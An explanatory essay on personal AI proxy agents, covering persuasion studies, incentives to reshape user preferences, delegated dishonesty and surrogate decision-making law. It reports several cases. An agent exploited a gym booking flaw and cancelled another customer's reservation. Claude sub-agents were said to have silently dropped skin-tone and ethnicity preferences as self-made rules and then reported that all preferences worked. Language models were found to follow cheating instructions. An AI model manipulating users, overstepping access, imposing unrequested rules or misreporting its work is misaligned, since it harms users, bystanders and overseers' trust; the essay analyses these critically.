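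AI is now very persuasive in open conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts had chosen the issue and researched it beforehand. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

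People may act, for example by donating, without changing their minds, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour and attitudes separately. It found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Dana's agent might likewise talk her into one dinner without changing her feelings about her brother.

Much of this persuasion works by giving people reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even though nobody had told it to persuade them. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did much worse. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes this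 kind of persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found a different asymmetry in conversations where an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make anyone more confident. If this also holds for personal matters, an agent could more easily weaken Dana's wish to see her family than create such a wish.

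Writing assistants can shift users' opinions without arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant, built on the now obsolete GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey immediately afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way. The shift may not have lasted, but proxy agents draft replies all day and could repeat the effect. For example, if Dana approves a warm message to her brother that she would not have written herself, she may conclude from it that she feels warmly towards him.

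Large effects are hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats expert persuaders in studies but sees no evidence that it persuades people in the real world. Velez and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. This is less of an obstacle for a personal agent, because its user comes to it for advice.

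### Why changing the user can pay

A system can have an incentive to change its user even if its makers want only to satisfy her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show this with a model in which the system's actions can alter the person's preferences. At each step t, the system takes an action a in a situation s. The person judges the result according to her state of mind at that moment, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system that maximises her satisfaction as she goes along maximises the sum

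R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + …

where R is how good each result seems to her at the time. This sounds kind, but the system can raise the sum in two ways. It can choose actions that suit her current θ, or it can choose actions that move her to a θ that is easier to please.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out hating such material and rates the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates every later showing at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps in a row is worth

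−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

After two steps the system breaks even, after three it is 100 ahead, and after thirty it is 2,800 ahead. The best strategy is therefore to convert Bob, although he would have refused if asked at the start. Training that rewards whatever produced the highest total is enough to lead to this strategy, even if no programmer intends it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can satisfy her more on average in the second state than it could in the first, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy changes her.

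Dana could be in such a case. Helping her make up with her brother would mean awkward phone calls and perhaps a bad evening or two. An agent trained on how content she seems each week might score better if she stopped wanting to reconcile, because then his replies couldn't disappoint her. It could change what she wants with a few sympathetic remarks about how peaceful things have been.

The obvious fixes also have faults. If the system counts only the preferences a person had at the start, it can lock the person into them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one. Asking him again later won't help, because by then he will say he likes being one. Judging everything by the person's final opinion is worse, because it rewards the system for changing the person into someone who approves.

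Shortening the horizon over which a system optimizes removes some incentives and creates others. A news site that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, because the resulting loss of readers' trust counts only over a longer horizon.

The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues propose allows a system to influence someone only if all of her possible selves would judge the outcome at least as good as inaction. Bob before and after his conversion would disagree, so in his case the rule permits only inaction. Inaction is safe for a video site, but it works less well for a proxy agent that already controls the inbox, because an invitation may lapse if the agent does nothing.

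Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. They remain fairly optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. Their deliberately simple examples show that the incentive exists, but the field experiments are still needed to measure how much it affects real systems.

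### The agent's own refusals

A proxy agent can distort its user's record without changing her at all. Suppose a user answers ten invitations herself and accepts four. Her agent takes over and predicts her answer to each new invitation. At 40%, a refusal is always the likelier answer, so the agent declines the next ten. If it logs those refusals as her behaviour, the record now shows 4 acceptances out of 20. After n refusals by the agent, her apparent acceptance rate is

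4 / (10 + n)

| Refusals by the agent | Rate from the whole record | Rate from her own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 30 | 10% | 40% |

The user has not made a choice since the tenth invitation, but she now looks like someone who almost never goes out. Each refusal also makes the next one seem better supported.

The problem starts before the agent logs anything. A woman used to go to four events in ten, but she now goes to none because the agent always chose the likelier answer to each invitation. If her tastes had stayed the same, she would have wanted to accept about four of the first ten invitations it declined. The mistake doesn't show up in the log, because the agent's predictions perfectly match a record of its own choices.

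Labelling every entry with who acted prevents this. The agent needs at least three labels, because its user's involvement comes in degrees.

1. **The user decided.** She answered the invitation herself, without a draft or a prediction in front of her. These entries are the evidence about her preferences.
2. **The user approved.** The agent drafted an answer and she let it go. Such an entry is weaker evidence, because she might have approved the opposite draft too.
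3. **The agent decided.** The entry is evidence about the agent. It should stay in the log so that she can check what went out in her name, but it should not count towards her acceptance rate.

If she later reverses one of the agent's refusals, that is a new decision of her own and belongs under the first label. If she doesn't, the agent learns very little, since she may not have noticed the refusal.

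Summaries also have to keep the labels. "She rarely accepts invitations" hides the fact that the agent declined thirty of the forty, while "She accepted 4 of the 10 invitations she answered herself, all before March" shows which answers were hers. Users are unlikely to notice the difference, because they write so little of the record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had made about people who donated their data. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". About 38% of all the entries recorded something the user desired.

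That study also found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, so a memory that the software writes isn't necessarily wrong. But ChatGPT's entries came from conversations the user took part in, whereas a proxy agent adds entries about things it did while she was asleep.

Labels protect the old evidence but don't add to it. After the agent has declined thirty invitations, it still has only ten answers from its user, and they are getting older. It should pass some new invitations to her without a draft reply or a guess at her answer, and pick a few of them at random. If it showed her only the borderline ones, it would learn little about whether she wants the invitations it confidently declines.

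A label also can't undo what happened outside the log. After enough refusals, the user's friends may stop inviting her. She gets used to free evenings and, when her agent finally asks, says that she never much liked parties. This entry would be labeled correctly, because she did say it herself.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what seems available. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Such preferences are a problem for anyone who measures welfare by satisfied wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because it doesn't want them, and someone who had put them out of reach would have done it no harm.

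Elster contrasted this with deliberately changing one's own desires. Someone who can't afford to travel may decide to cultivate an interest in local birds and know why she is doing it, whereas the fox doesn't notice its taste changing. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. A woman who has tried city life and hated it will probably still hate it if someone offers her a flat there. If she dismissed the city only because she couldn't move, an affordable flat might quickly change her mind.

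The standard reply is that all preferences have causes. People grow up liking the food their parents cooked and speaking a language they never chose. If outside causes discredited a wish, an agent would have no wishes left to follow. It would also be insulting to discount every wish that hardship has influenced. A musician who loses her hearing and comes to love gardening has adapted to her circumstances, but her love of gardening deserves as much respect as her earlier love of music.

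So the objection must be to certain causes. The philosopher John Christman suggested that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. The gardener can look back on her adjustment without regret, but the user who says she never liked parties might react differently if she learned that her agent had declined thirty invitations.

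Bob's case exposes a weakness in Christman's test. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he may be grateful to the system that showed them to him. Carroll and colleagues add that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence was legitimate, because the same model can also describe a change that seems welcome. If the example were instead a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, most people would side with the child's later self.

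The most useful differences for an agent are those it can check in its own log, such as whether it gave the user reasons she could inspect or just stopped showing her something, whether she could have chosen otherwise at the time, and whether she knew what the agent was doing. A wish looks doubtful if it appeared after the agent had quietly removed the alternative, and more so if it made the agent's work easier or its maker richer.

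Suppose Dana now says, "I don't really want to see him anyway." Her agent should accept this if she says it after reading an old letter about the money he took from their mother, because the letter gives her a reason. But if the agent has ranked his messages last for the past six months, she may be adjusting to a lack of contact that the agent helped cause.

Even then, the agent has no right to overrule her. It suspects that it influenced her wish, but she may have come to the same view anyway. If it accepted the dinner because Dana might have wanted to go had the software not influenced her, it would be shaping her again. The agent can instead undo its part as far as possible by telling her that it had ranked his messages last, showing her the ones she missed, and putting new ones where she will see them. If she still doesn't want to see him after that, the agent should treat the wish as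 hers.

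## What changes when the agent's act affects other people?

Even if Dana's agent knew exactly what she wanted, its reply would still affect her brother, who has his own interest in how it treats him. An agent's acts can affect both recipients (the people it deals with in its user's name) and bystanders (people who never hear from it). If an agent cancels a stranger's booking to get its user a table at a full restaurant, the stranger is a bystander.

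Other people's claims more often limit how an agent may serve its user than which goals it may pursue. Dana's brother has no right to her company, so her agent can decline for her without wronging him. But he does have a claim not to be told that she is abroad when she is at home.

If an agent only followed Dana's wishes, her brother's protection would depend on how much she cares about him. Most users care about other people, and someone who acts from what Sen called commitment will even put their interests ahead of her own, so an accurate agent would often respect other people's claims. But if Dana were angry enough to want her brother hurt, the agent would hurt him.

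### A place on the waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an Australian named Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book his gym classes. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found it could cancel other customers' reservations and removed the person who was first in line, which moved Andrew up to third. He told the agent to put the other customer back, but it couldn't.

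Information Age reports that many people doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told the magazine that the latest models from the top labs usually refuse to do such things. He also noted that the report didn't specify which Claude model Andrew had used.

The agent was right that Andrew wanted to move up the queue, but he could do so only if someone ahead of him left, so his request concerned other people from the start. An agent that predicted his reflective preference might have stopped, since he tried to reverse the removal when he heard about it. But the customer in first place would then have been protected only because Andrew happened to object. If he had been delighted, the customer would still have lost the place, and an agent guided only by his preferences would have had no reason to hold back.

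Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where other users may be involved. Following that advice would probably have helped here. But Andrew could only give up his own place on the list, and his approval wouldn't have made it acceptable to take someone else's.

### Leaving the lie to the machine

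Sometimes a user half knows that getting what she wants will involve a lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they don't have to spell it out. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls totaled 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

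People in one group reported the die rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 2 when the die showed a 2. Others chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated, or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the first experiment, with 597 people, these groups had to delegate. In the second, with 801 people, they could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were nearly the same in both experiments.

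| How people reported the rolls | Honest | Nearest guide for a personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | None, because the user acts |
| Through explicit rules | 75% | A precise stated preference |
| Through example data | 50% | The behavioural record |
| Through a broad goal | 15% | A general stated preference, or a reflective preference |

An agent that follows its user's behavioural record may learn to lie without being told to. If she has often got out of dinners by claiming to be ill, the agent may make the same claim for her. A broad goal, such as "bring me closer to my family" or "do what I would want after thinking it through", gives the agent even less guidance about what it may tell other people. The guides that require the least input from the user may therefore also protect other people the least.

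The experiment only loosely matches the three guides. Participants picked a data set knowing how it would affect their pay, whereas people don't write messages to train an agent. The 15% figure also reflects a strict standard, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and someone who moved it a single notch was classed as a partial cheat.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a personal agent. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules. Human assistants who received the instructions often refused to cheat, although refusing cost them money. In this task and another about tax evasion, they carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude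 3.5 Sonnet, were long out of date by late 2026, so the figures may not hold for current agents. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message.

A secretary who refuses to write the false excuse "she's in hospital" protects the recipient from a lie, and replacing the secretary with a compliant agent removes that protection. Customers may want it removed. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports, people preferred dishonest agents.

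### When planning ahead makes people fairer

This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch that people were more considerate when they programmed a machine than when they acted for themselves. Their experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

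Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played ten rounds of a game in groups of four. Each player decided whether to turn on the air conditioning after their simulated car came to a stop. As in any prisoner's dilemma, each player gained by turning it on, but all of them did better if everyone left it off. Half decided in the moment and half programmed the car in advance, and those who programmed it were more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

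*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle beforehand. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the same effect persisted when people could reprogram their cars during the game, and appeared in an abstract version without cars. The researchers had expected delegation to make people more selfish, Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*. He thinks people give more weight to fairness when they have to consider their choices in advance.

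The two sets of experiments differ in what tempted people and in how openly they had to give in. Cool air is an immediate reward that becomes less prominent when people plan ahead, but extra cents are about as attractive in advance as on the spot. The drivers also had to choose the selfish act itself, whereas people who set the dial could ask for profit and leave the lying to the program.

This doesn't explain everything, because even explicit rules reduced honesty from 95% to 75%, which surprised Köbis and colleagues. Perhaps it is easier to write one dishonest set of rules than to type a series of false reports. Neither team varied both the timing of the instructions and their vagueness, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, an agent should get precise instructions at a calm moment. Dana's agent could ask her on a quiet Sunday whether it may invent an excuse when it declines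 an invitation, so that she would have to permit the lie explicitly.

### Leaving out hostile wishes

Some users would let their agent give a false excuse, and some want much worse things. One proposal is preference laundering, which ignores any of a person's preferences that are hostile, prejudiced or ill-formed.

John Harsanyi needed this for his version of utilitarianism, which adds up how far each policy satisfies everyone's preferences. Suppose three people would each gain 4 units of satisfaction from seeing a fourth humiliated, and the fourth would lose 10. The total is

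3 × 4 − 10 = 2

so the sum favours humiliating him. In 1977 Harsanyi proposed excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Without the three gains, the total is −10. He argued that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help him hurt another.

In his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", the political theorist Robert Goodin defended ignoring some preferences. He distinguished input filters, which leave out certain preferences, from output filters, such as rights that rule out certain results whatever people prefer. Goodin thought that ignoring a person's preference can be a way of respecting that person, since people often have wishes they would rather not have or would be ashamed to defend in public. He also argued that if we count people's preferences because we respect people,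 we have reason not to count a preference for degrading them.

But whoever decides which preferences to exclude will probably use their own values to do it. In 1950, many respectable people would have excluded a man's wish to live with another man as ill-formed. Even malice can be hard to identify. A woman who hopes that her former boss's restaurant fails may be vindictive, or she may know that he cheats his staff.

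Harsanyi's rule was also meant for adding up the preferences of a whole society, whereas a proxy agent acts for one person, and an output filter is usually enough. If Dana wants to humiliate her brother, her agent can record that wish accurately and still decline to write a message that would humiliate him. If it ignores the wish, it may misunderstand her next request.

### Keeper's missing preferences

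In late November 2026, the dating service Keeper accused Claude of applying an input filter that nobody had asked for. Jake Kozloski, Keeper's chief executive, said Claude had dropped members' skin-tone preferences from the company's code.

Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, summarises the timeline that Kozloski published. On October 15, an engineer told Claude to benchmark every stated preference about looks, including skin tone. Five days later, Keeper's head of machine learning asked Claude to include both members' ethnicities in the attraction model, and Claude agreed. About an hour later, a sub-agent (a helper that handles part of a larger task) labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless the company's leaders approved. Another sub-agent soon extended the block to skin tone. Claude then left skin tone out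 of a shortened update to the leaders. On November 19, it drafted another update saying that all stated preferences were working.

Keeper found the change in an audit that used Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It estimated that about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks had lost them. The filter deleted whole entries, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both preferences. Antipov (2026), in *Наняли программиста, получили цензора. Разработчики обвинили Claude в скрытом саботаже*, reports that almost a quarter of the affected cases lost unrelated characteristics in this way. That would be about 1.6% of members with written preferences about looks. He also reports that the edit had passed review on November 6 as a bug fix, and that nobody had independently audited Keeper's evidence.

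*One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work. Its spokesperson Edwin Arbus said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. He added that users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules. To do that, however, they would first have to suspect that a rule existed. Whether the behavior is sabotage or overcaution matters for deciding whom to blame, but it makes no difference to a member whose preferences vanished.

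Harsanyi probably would not have excluded these preferences, because someone can want a light-skinned partner without wishing anyone harm. Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, which concern what other people should get, but not personal ones, which concern a person's own life. A member's choice of partner is personal, so it would count by his test too.

There is still a case against using skin tone. If many members filter by it, darker-skinned members get fewer introductions, and the service helps pass on an old prejudice. But silently ignoring the preference doesn't remove the prejudice. A darker-skinned member might spend an evening with someone who had asked not to meet people like her, and neither would know why the service had matched them.

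### Refusing openly and altering silently

Claude could have told the engineer that it would not build a skin-tone filter. Refusing would also have imposed a value on Keeper, but the company could have argued, reconsidered or used another model. Instead, if Kozloski's account is right, Keeper's leaders believed the service was using preferences that it had in fact discarded.

Anthropic had already faced a dispute over hidden limits in June. In the documentation for its model Fable 5, it announced safeguards that "will not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective at some AI research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry, in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and, according to Antipov, dropped the practice after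 two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the company kept some restrictions, partly for national security reasons. Pearl points out that people expect a model to refuse some requests, but not to pretend to cooperate and then do poor work.

A personal agent can often change a message unnoticed, because its user may never read what it sends. Suppose Dana tells her agent to write "Don't contact me again" to her brother, and the agent judges this needlessly cruel. It can tell her so, suggest a gentler sentence, or refuse to send the message. If it softens the words and reports that it sent hers, it deceives both of them. Her brother thinks she feels more warmly toward him than she does, and when he writes again, she thinks he has ignored her request.

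### Apologies, condolences and invitations

Some messages lose their point if the person didn't choose to send them. An agent's yes to a dinner invitation is still useful to a host who needs to know how many people to cook for. But when someone apologises, she admits to the person she hurt that she did wrong, and takes responsibility for it. If Dana's agent writes "I'm sorry I disappeared" to her brother before she has thought about it, she hasn't admitted anything. Even if the agent correctly infers that she is sorry, it can only tell him so, as a friend could, and he would still be waiting for her apology.

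A condolence letter shows that somebody stopped to think about the bereaved person. If an agent spots a death notice and sends a graceful paragraph within a minute, the bereaved person receives a letter even though nobody stopped to think about them.

The sender of a personal message doesn't have to write the words herself. People buy printed cards and dictate letters, and few recipients mind, because the sender still decided to write and meant the message. So an agent can tell its user that a colleague's father has died, find the address and help with the wording. Someone whose disability makes writing slow may not write at all without that help.

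A test that often helps is whether the recipient would feel cheated if they learned how the message came about. The answer depends partly on custom, which can change. For example, many people once thought it was rude to type a personal letter.

Dana's brother needs a yes or no so that he can plan the dinner, and an agent could give him one. But after two years of silence, her reply would also be the first sign that she is willing to talk to him. If he later learned that software had sent it while she was in a meeting, he might reasonably decide that he had learned nothing about her from it.

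### What recipients should know

Recipients often can't tell who wrote a message. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating app variants for American users. The studio presented the apps as fully human, but three in four profiles were AI. This was commercial deception, whereas a proxy agent represents a real person. But the strangers who judged Jack Luo by the dating profile his agent had written also needed to know that he hadn't approved it.

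A label that says "AI-generated" doesn't tell a recipient whether the message reflects the user's real views. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) discusses "twin agents", which represent a real person's knowledge and views to colleagues while that person is away. When such an agent gives a surprising answer, a colleague can't tell whether the agent has an inaccurate picture of the person, the language model has made an error, or the colleague never knew the person's real view. If Dana's brother got a cold refusal from her agent, he would have the same problem, and he might blame her for a mistake the software made.

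Andersson and Elmqvist propose that twin agents distinguish what the person wrote from what the agent inferred, show the source where possible, and give colleagues an easy way to check with the real person. They base this on designing such a system and have not yet tested it with users. In a family message, showing the source could seriously breach privacy. Dana's brother should know whether she has seen the reply, but he has no right to read what she told a friend about him.

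Disclosing that the agent is a machine may make negotiations harder for the user. de Melo, Terada and Santos (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that people tend to see machines as "them" and cooperate less with them than with humans. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that newer agents can overcome this disadvantage by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically, so an honest agent may still negotiate well. Either way, a seller's reluctance to bargain with a machine doesn't give the user the right to trick him into it.

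### Whether a stand-in may commit its user

Andersson and Elmqvist hold that a twin agent should "never" impersonate the person it represents or commit actions on that person's behalf. This rule suits an agent that answers questions from colleagues, because colleagues want to know what the person thinks and can wait for a decision.

Applying the ban on commitments to every proxy agent would rule out much of what makes these agents useful. An agent that could never commit its user couldn't book a table, confirm a dentist's appointment or accept an offer for her old bicycle. Businesses already delegate more than this. AI agents from Pactum negotiate with vendors for Walmart and close deals in days, where people took weeks or months. Wider authority may also help people who find it hard to bargain or say no.

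Keeping the ban on impersonation would limit the agent much less, because an agent can make commitments for its user without pretending to be her. A human assistant can accept a meeting for her manager and sign the email with her own name. An AI agent could likewise say what it is and whether its answer is final. The case for letting it make commitments is strongest when the other person mainly needs a result and the user can cancel without letting anyone down.

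Dana's agent could follow this approach and tell her brother, "I'm Dana's AI assistant. She hasn't seen your invitation yet, but I'll show it to her tonight." This message doesn't commit her to anything, and it may be entirely true. But he would also learn from it that software reads his messages before she does. That could hurt him, and Dana may not want him to know.

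## What do the rules for human proxies say?

Relatives, doctors and lawyers already have rules for making decisions on other people's behalf. The medical rules mostly cover patients who can't speak for themselves, while the law of agency covers people who could act for themselves but have asked someone else to do it. Both are relevant to what Dana's agent may do with her brother's invitation.

### The order of the standards

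At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units result from decisions to withhold or withdraw life support, but only about 5% of patients can make these decisions themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* gives these figures and describes the ethical framework behind the law in many Western countries. A proxy, usually the next of kin, works through three standards in order:

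1. If the patient left instructions for this situation, known as an advance directive, the proxy follows them.
2. If she didn't, the proxy uses substituted judgement and decides as she would have decided.
3. If the proxy knows too little about her preferences to do that, the proxy acts in her best interests and chooses what is best for her.

A patient's own words therefore rank above anyone's prediction of what she would want, and a prediction ranks above other people's views of what is good for her. But an advance directive names a treatment and a situation, so it is much more specific than Dana's remark about her family. A proxy would probably treat the remark as evidence for predicting what Dana would want.

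*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the proxy ought to decide the same way. Better prediction helps answer only the factual question. Even if Dana's agent could predict with certainty that she would ignore the invitation, that alone would not show that the agent ought to ignore it for her.

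### England's mixture

English law combines the standards. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in her best interests. To work out what those are, section 4 requires them to consider, as far as they reasonably can:

- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision
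- anything else she would probably take into account, such as her obligations to her family.

They must also help her take part as far as practicable and, where practicable and appropriate, consult her carers and anyone she has named.

The government's explanatory notes, *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Commentary on Sections* (2005), describe the best-interests test as an objective test, not substituted judgement. No factor automatically takes priority, but a well-considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight.

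The judges moved the test closer to the patient's own point of view. In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered David James, a musician who had spent months on a ventilator with severe neurological damage. His hospital wanted to withhold three treatments, including CPR, if he got worse. An independent specialist first wrote that even his current treatment was inappropriate because he would never function as a musician again, but later withdrew this. James still kissed his wife and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone. The specialist had inferred too much from the fifty years of music that dominated the record of James's life.

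One appeal judge had proposed that, where a patient's wishes were in doubt, the court should assume he would want what a reasonable person would want. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that the test exists "to consider matters from the patient's point of view", though his wishes need not always prevail. James had died by then, and the court accepted that his final decline had justified withholding the treatments. An agent can easily make the appeal judge's assumption about its user. The energy agents in Fell's study, which resembled one another more than their users did, may have done something similar. Dana's agent should consider what Dana would think of the dinner, which may differ from what a reasonable sister would think.

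The Act also has tests for whether old instructions still apply. An advance decision to refuse treatment normally binds doctors as if the patient had made it today. She can withdraw it without writing anything down, and it also lapses if she does something clearly inconsistent with it. Nor does it apply if she failed to anticipate circumstances that would have affected her decision. By these tests, if Dana gave an instruction to accept every family dinner and later had an unforeseen quarrel with her brother, the instruction would not cover his dinners.

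Proxies are barred from some decisions altogether, such as consenting to marriage or sex on another person's behalf or casting that person's vote. Dana's apology to her brother would belong in the same category.

### Will and preferences

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), rejected best interests as a standard for adults. The committee wants governments to replace substitute decision-making with support, in which someone helps a person understand, decide and communicate, but she makes the decision. If, after significant efforts, nobody can determine what she wants, others must use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of her best interests. She also keeps the right to take risks and make mistakes.

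England's Act fails this standard because its final test is still the person's best interests. In recommendations that the International Disability Alliance (2025) compiled, the committee was still telling governments to abolish guardianship.

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues that the most accurate interpretation of a person's preferences isn't necessarily the best one, because interpreting people changes them. A supporter may change someone's preferences by offering her new options or by undermining her confidence. If the only test is whether the final interpretation fits her, both approaches pass. Dana's agent could make its interpretation accurate just by telling her every week that she seems to need distance from her brother until she agreed.

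### How often human proxies guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies on substituted judgement. Patients in these studies said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their proxies separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, the predictions were right about 68% of the time.

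*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that accuracy was 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health but only 58% when it involved dementia, a condition in which patients often need a proxy. Proxies the patient had chosen did no better than the default next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives.

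Later evidence is similar. Median agreement was 71% in the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares. Results conflict on whether prior discussion helps. One of those studies linked it to much better predictions, but *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, cites research in which planning ahead made little difference.

These percentages can also make proxies look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients considered a hypothetical stroke, and 195 of them wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Their proxies predicted the answers with 96% accuracy. Someone who had never met the patients and always guessed yes would have scored 97.5%. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

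kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group says yes. With p = 0.96 and e = 0.951, kappa is about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. An agent that had correctly predicted every day for two years that Dana wouldn't answer her brother would still be unable to explain why she hadn't.

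### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

A computer might predict a patient's wishes as accurately as a relative does, if knowing what most people want is enough. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule based on American surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. Those scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the proxies did better than their usual 68%.

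In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor based on this idea. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted large surveys of people's backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, which a model could use to estimate what a particular patient would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, which would be close to a personal agent with a long memory because it would be a language model with extra training on material the patient had produced, such as her social media posts.

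One objection to the original predictor is that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values, not the preferences of people who share her age or race. The personalised version partly answers this, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects that version too. A model could be unnecessary if a patient wrote plainly that she would refuse a ventilator, since her family can read that for themselves. If she never wrote about anything similar, the model would have little evidence to use and could be unhelpful. Most people have probably made a few relevant remarks among thousands of messages, and a model could help by finding those remarks and showing them to the family.

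Another objection is that predicting a patient's choice isn't the same as making a decision. Someone who decides can weigh the facts, surprise everyone who knows her, and answer for the result. But a relative using substituted judgement is also only predicting. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that relatives often predict badly and find the responsibility very stressful. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in advance whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide. If a patient had chosen the predictor, a hospital that used it would be carrying out her decision.

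Relatives may not want to give up the role of deciding for a patient. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Of these, 21 supported the idea of predictors, and the other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. But a major theme was that the proxies, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

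### Fifteen people train a proxy

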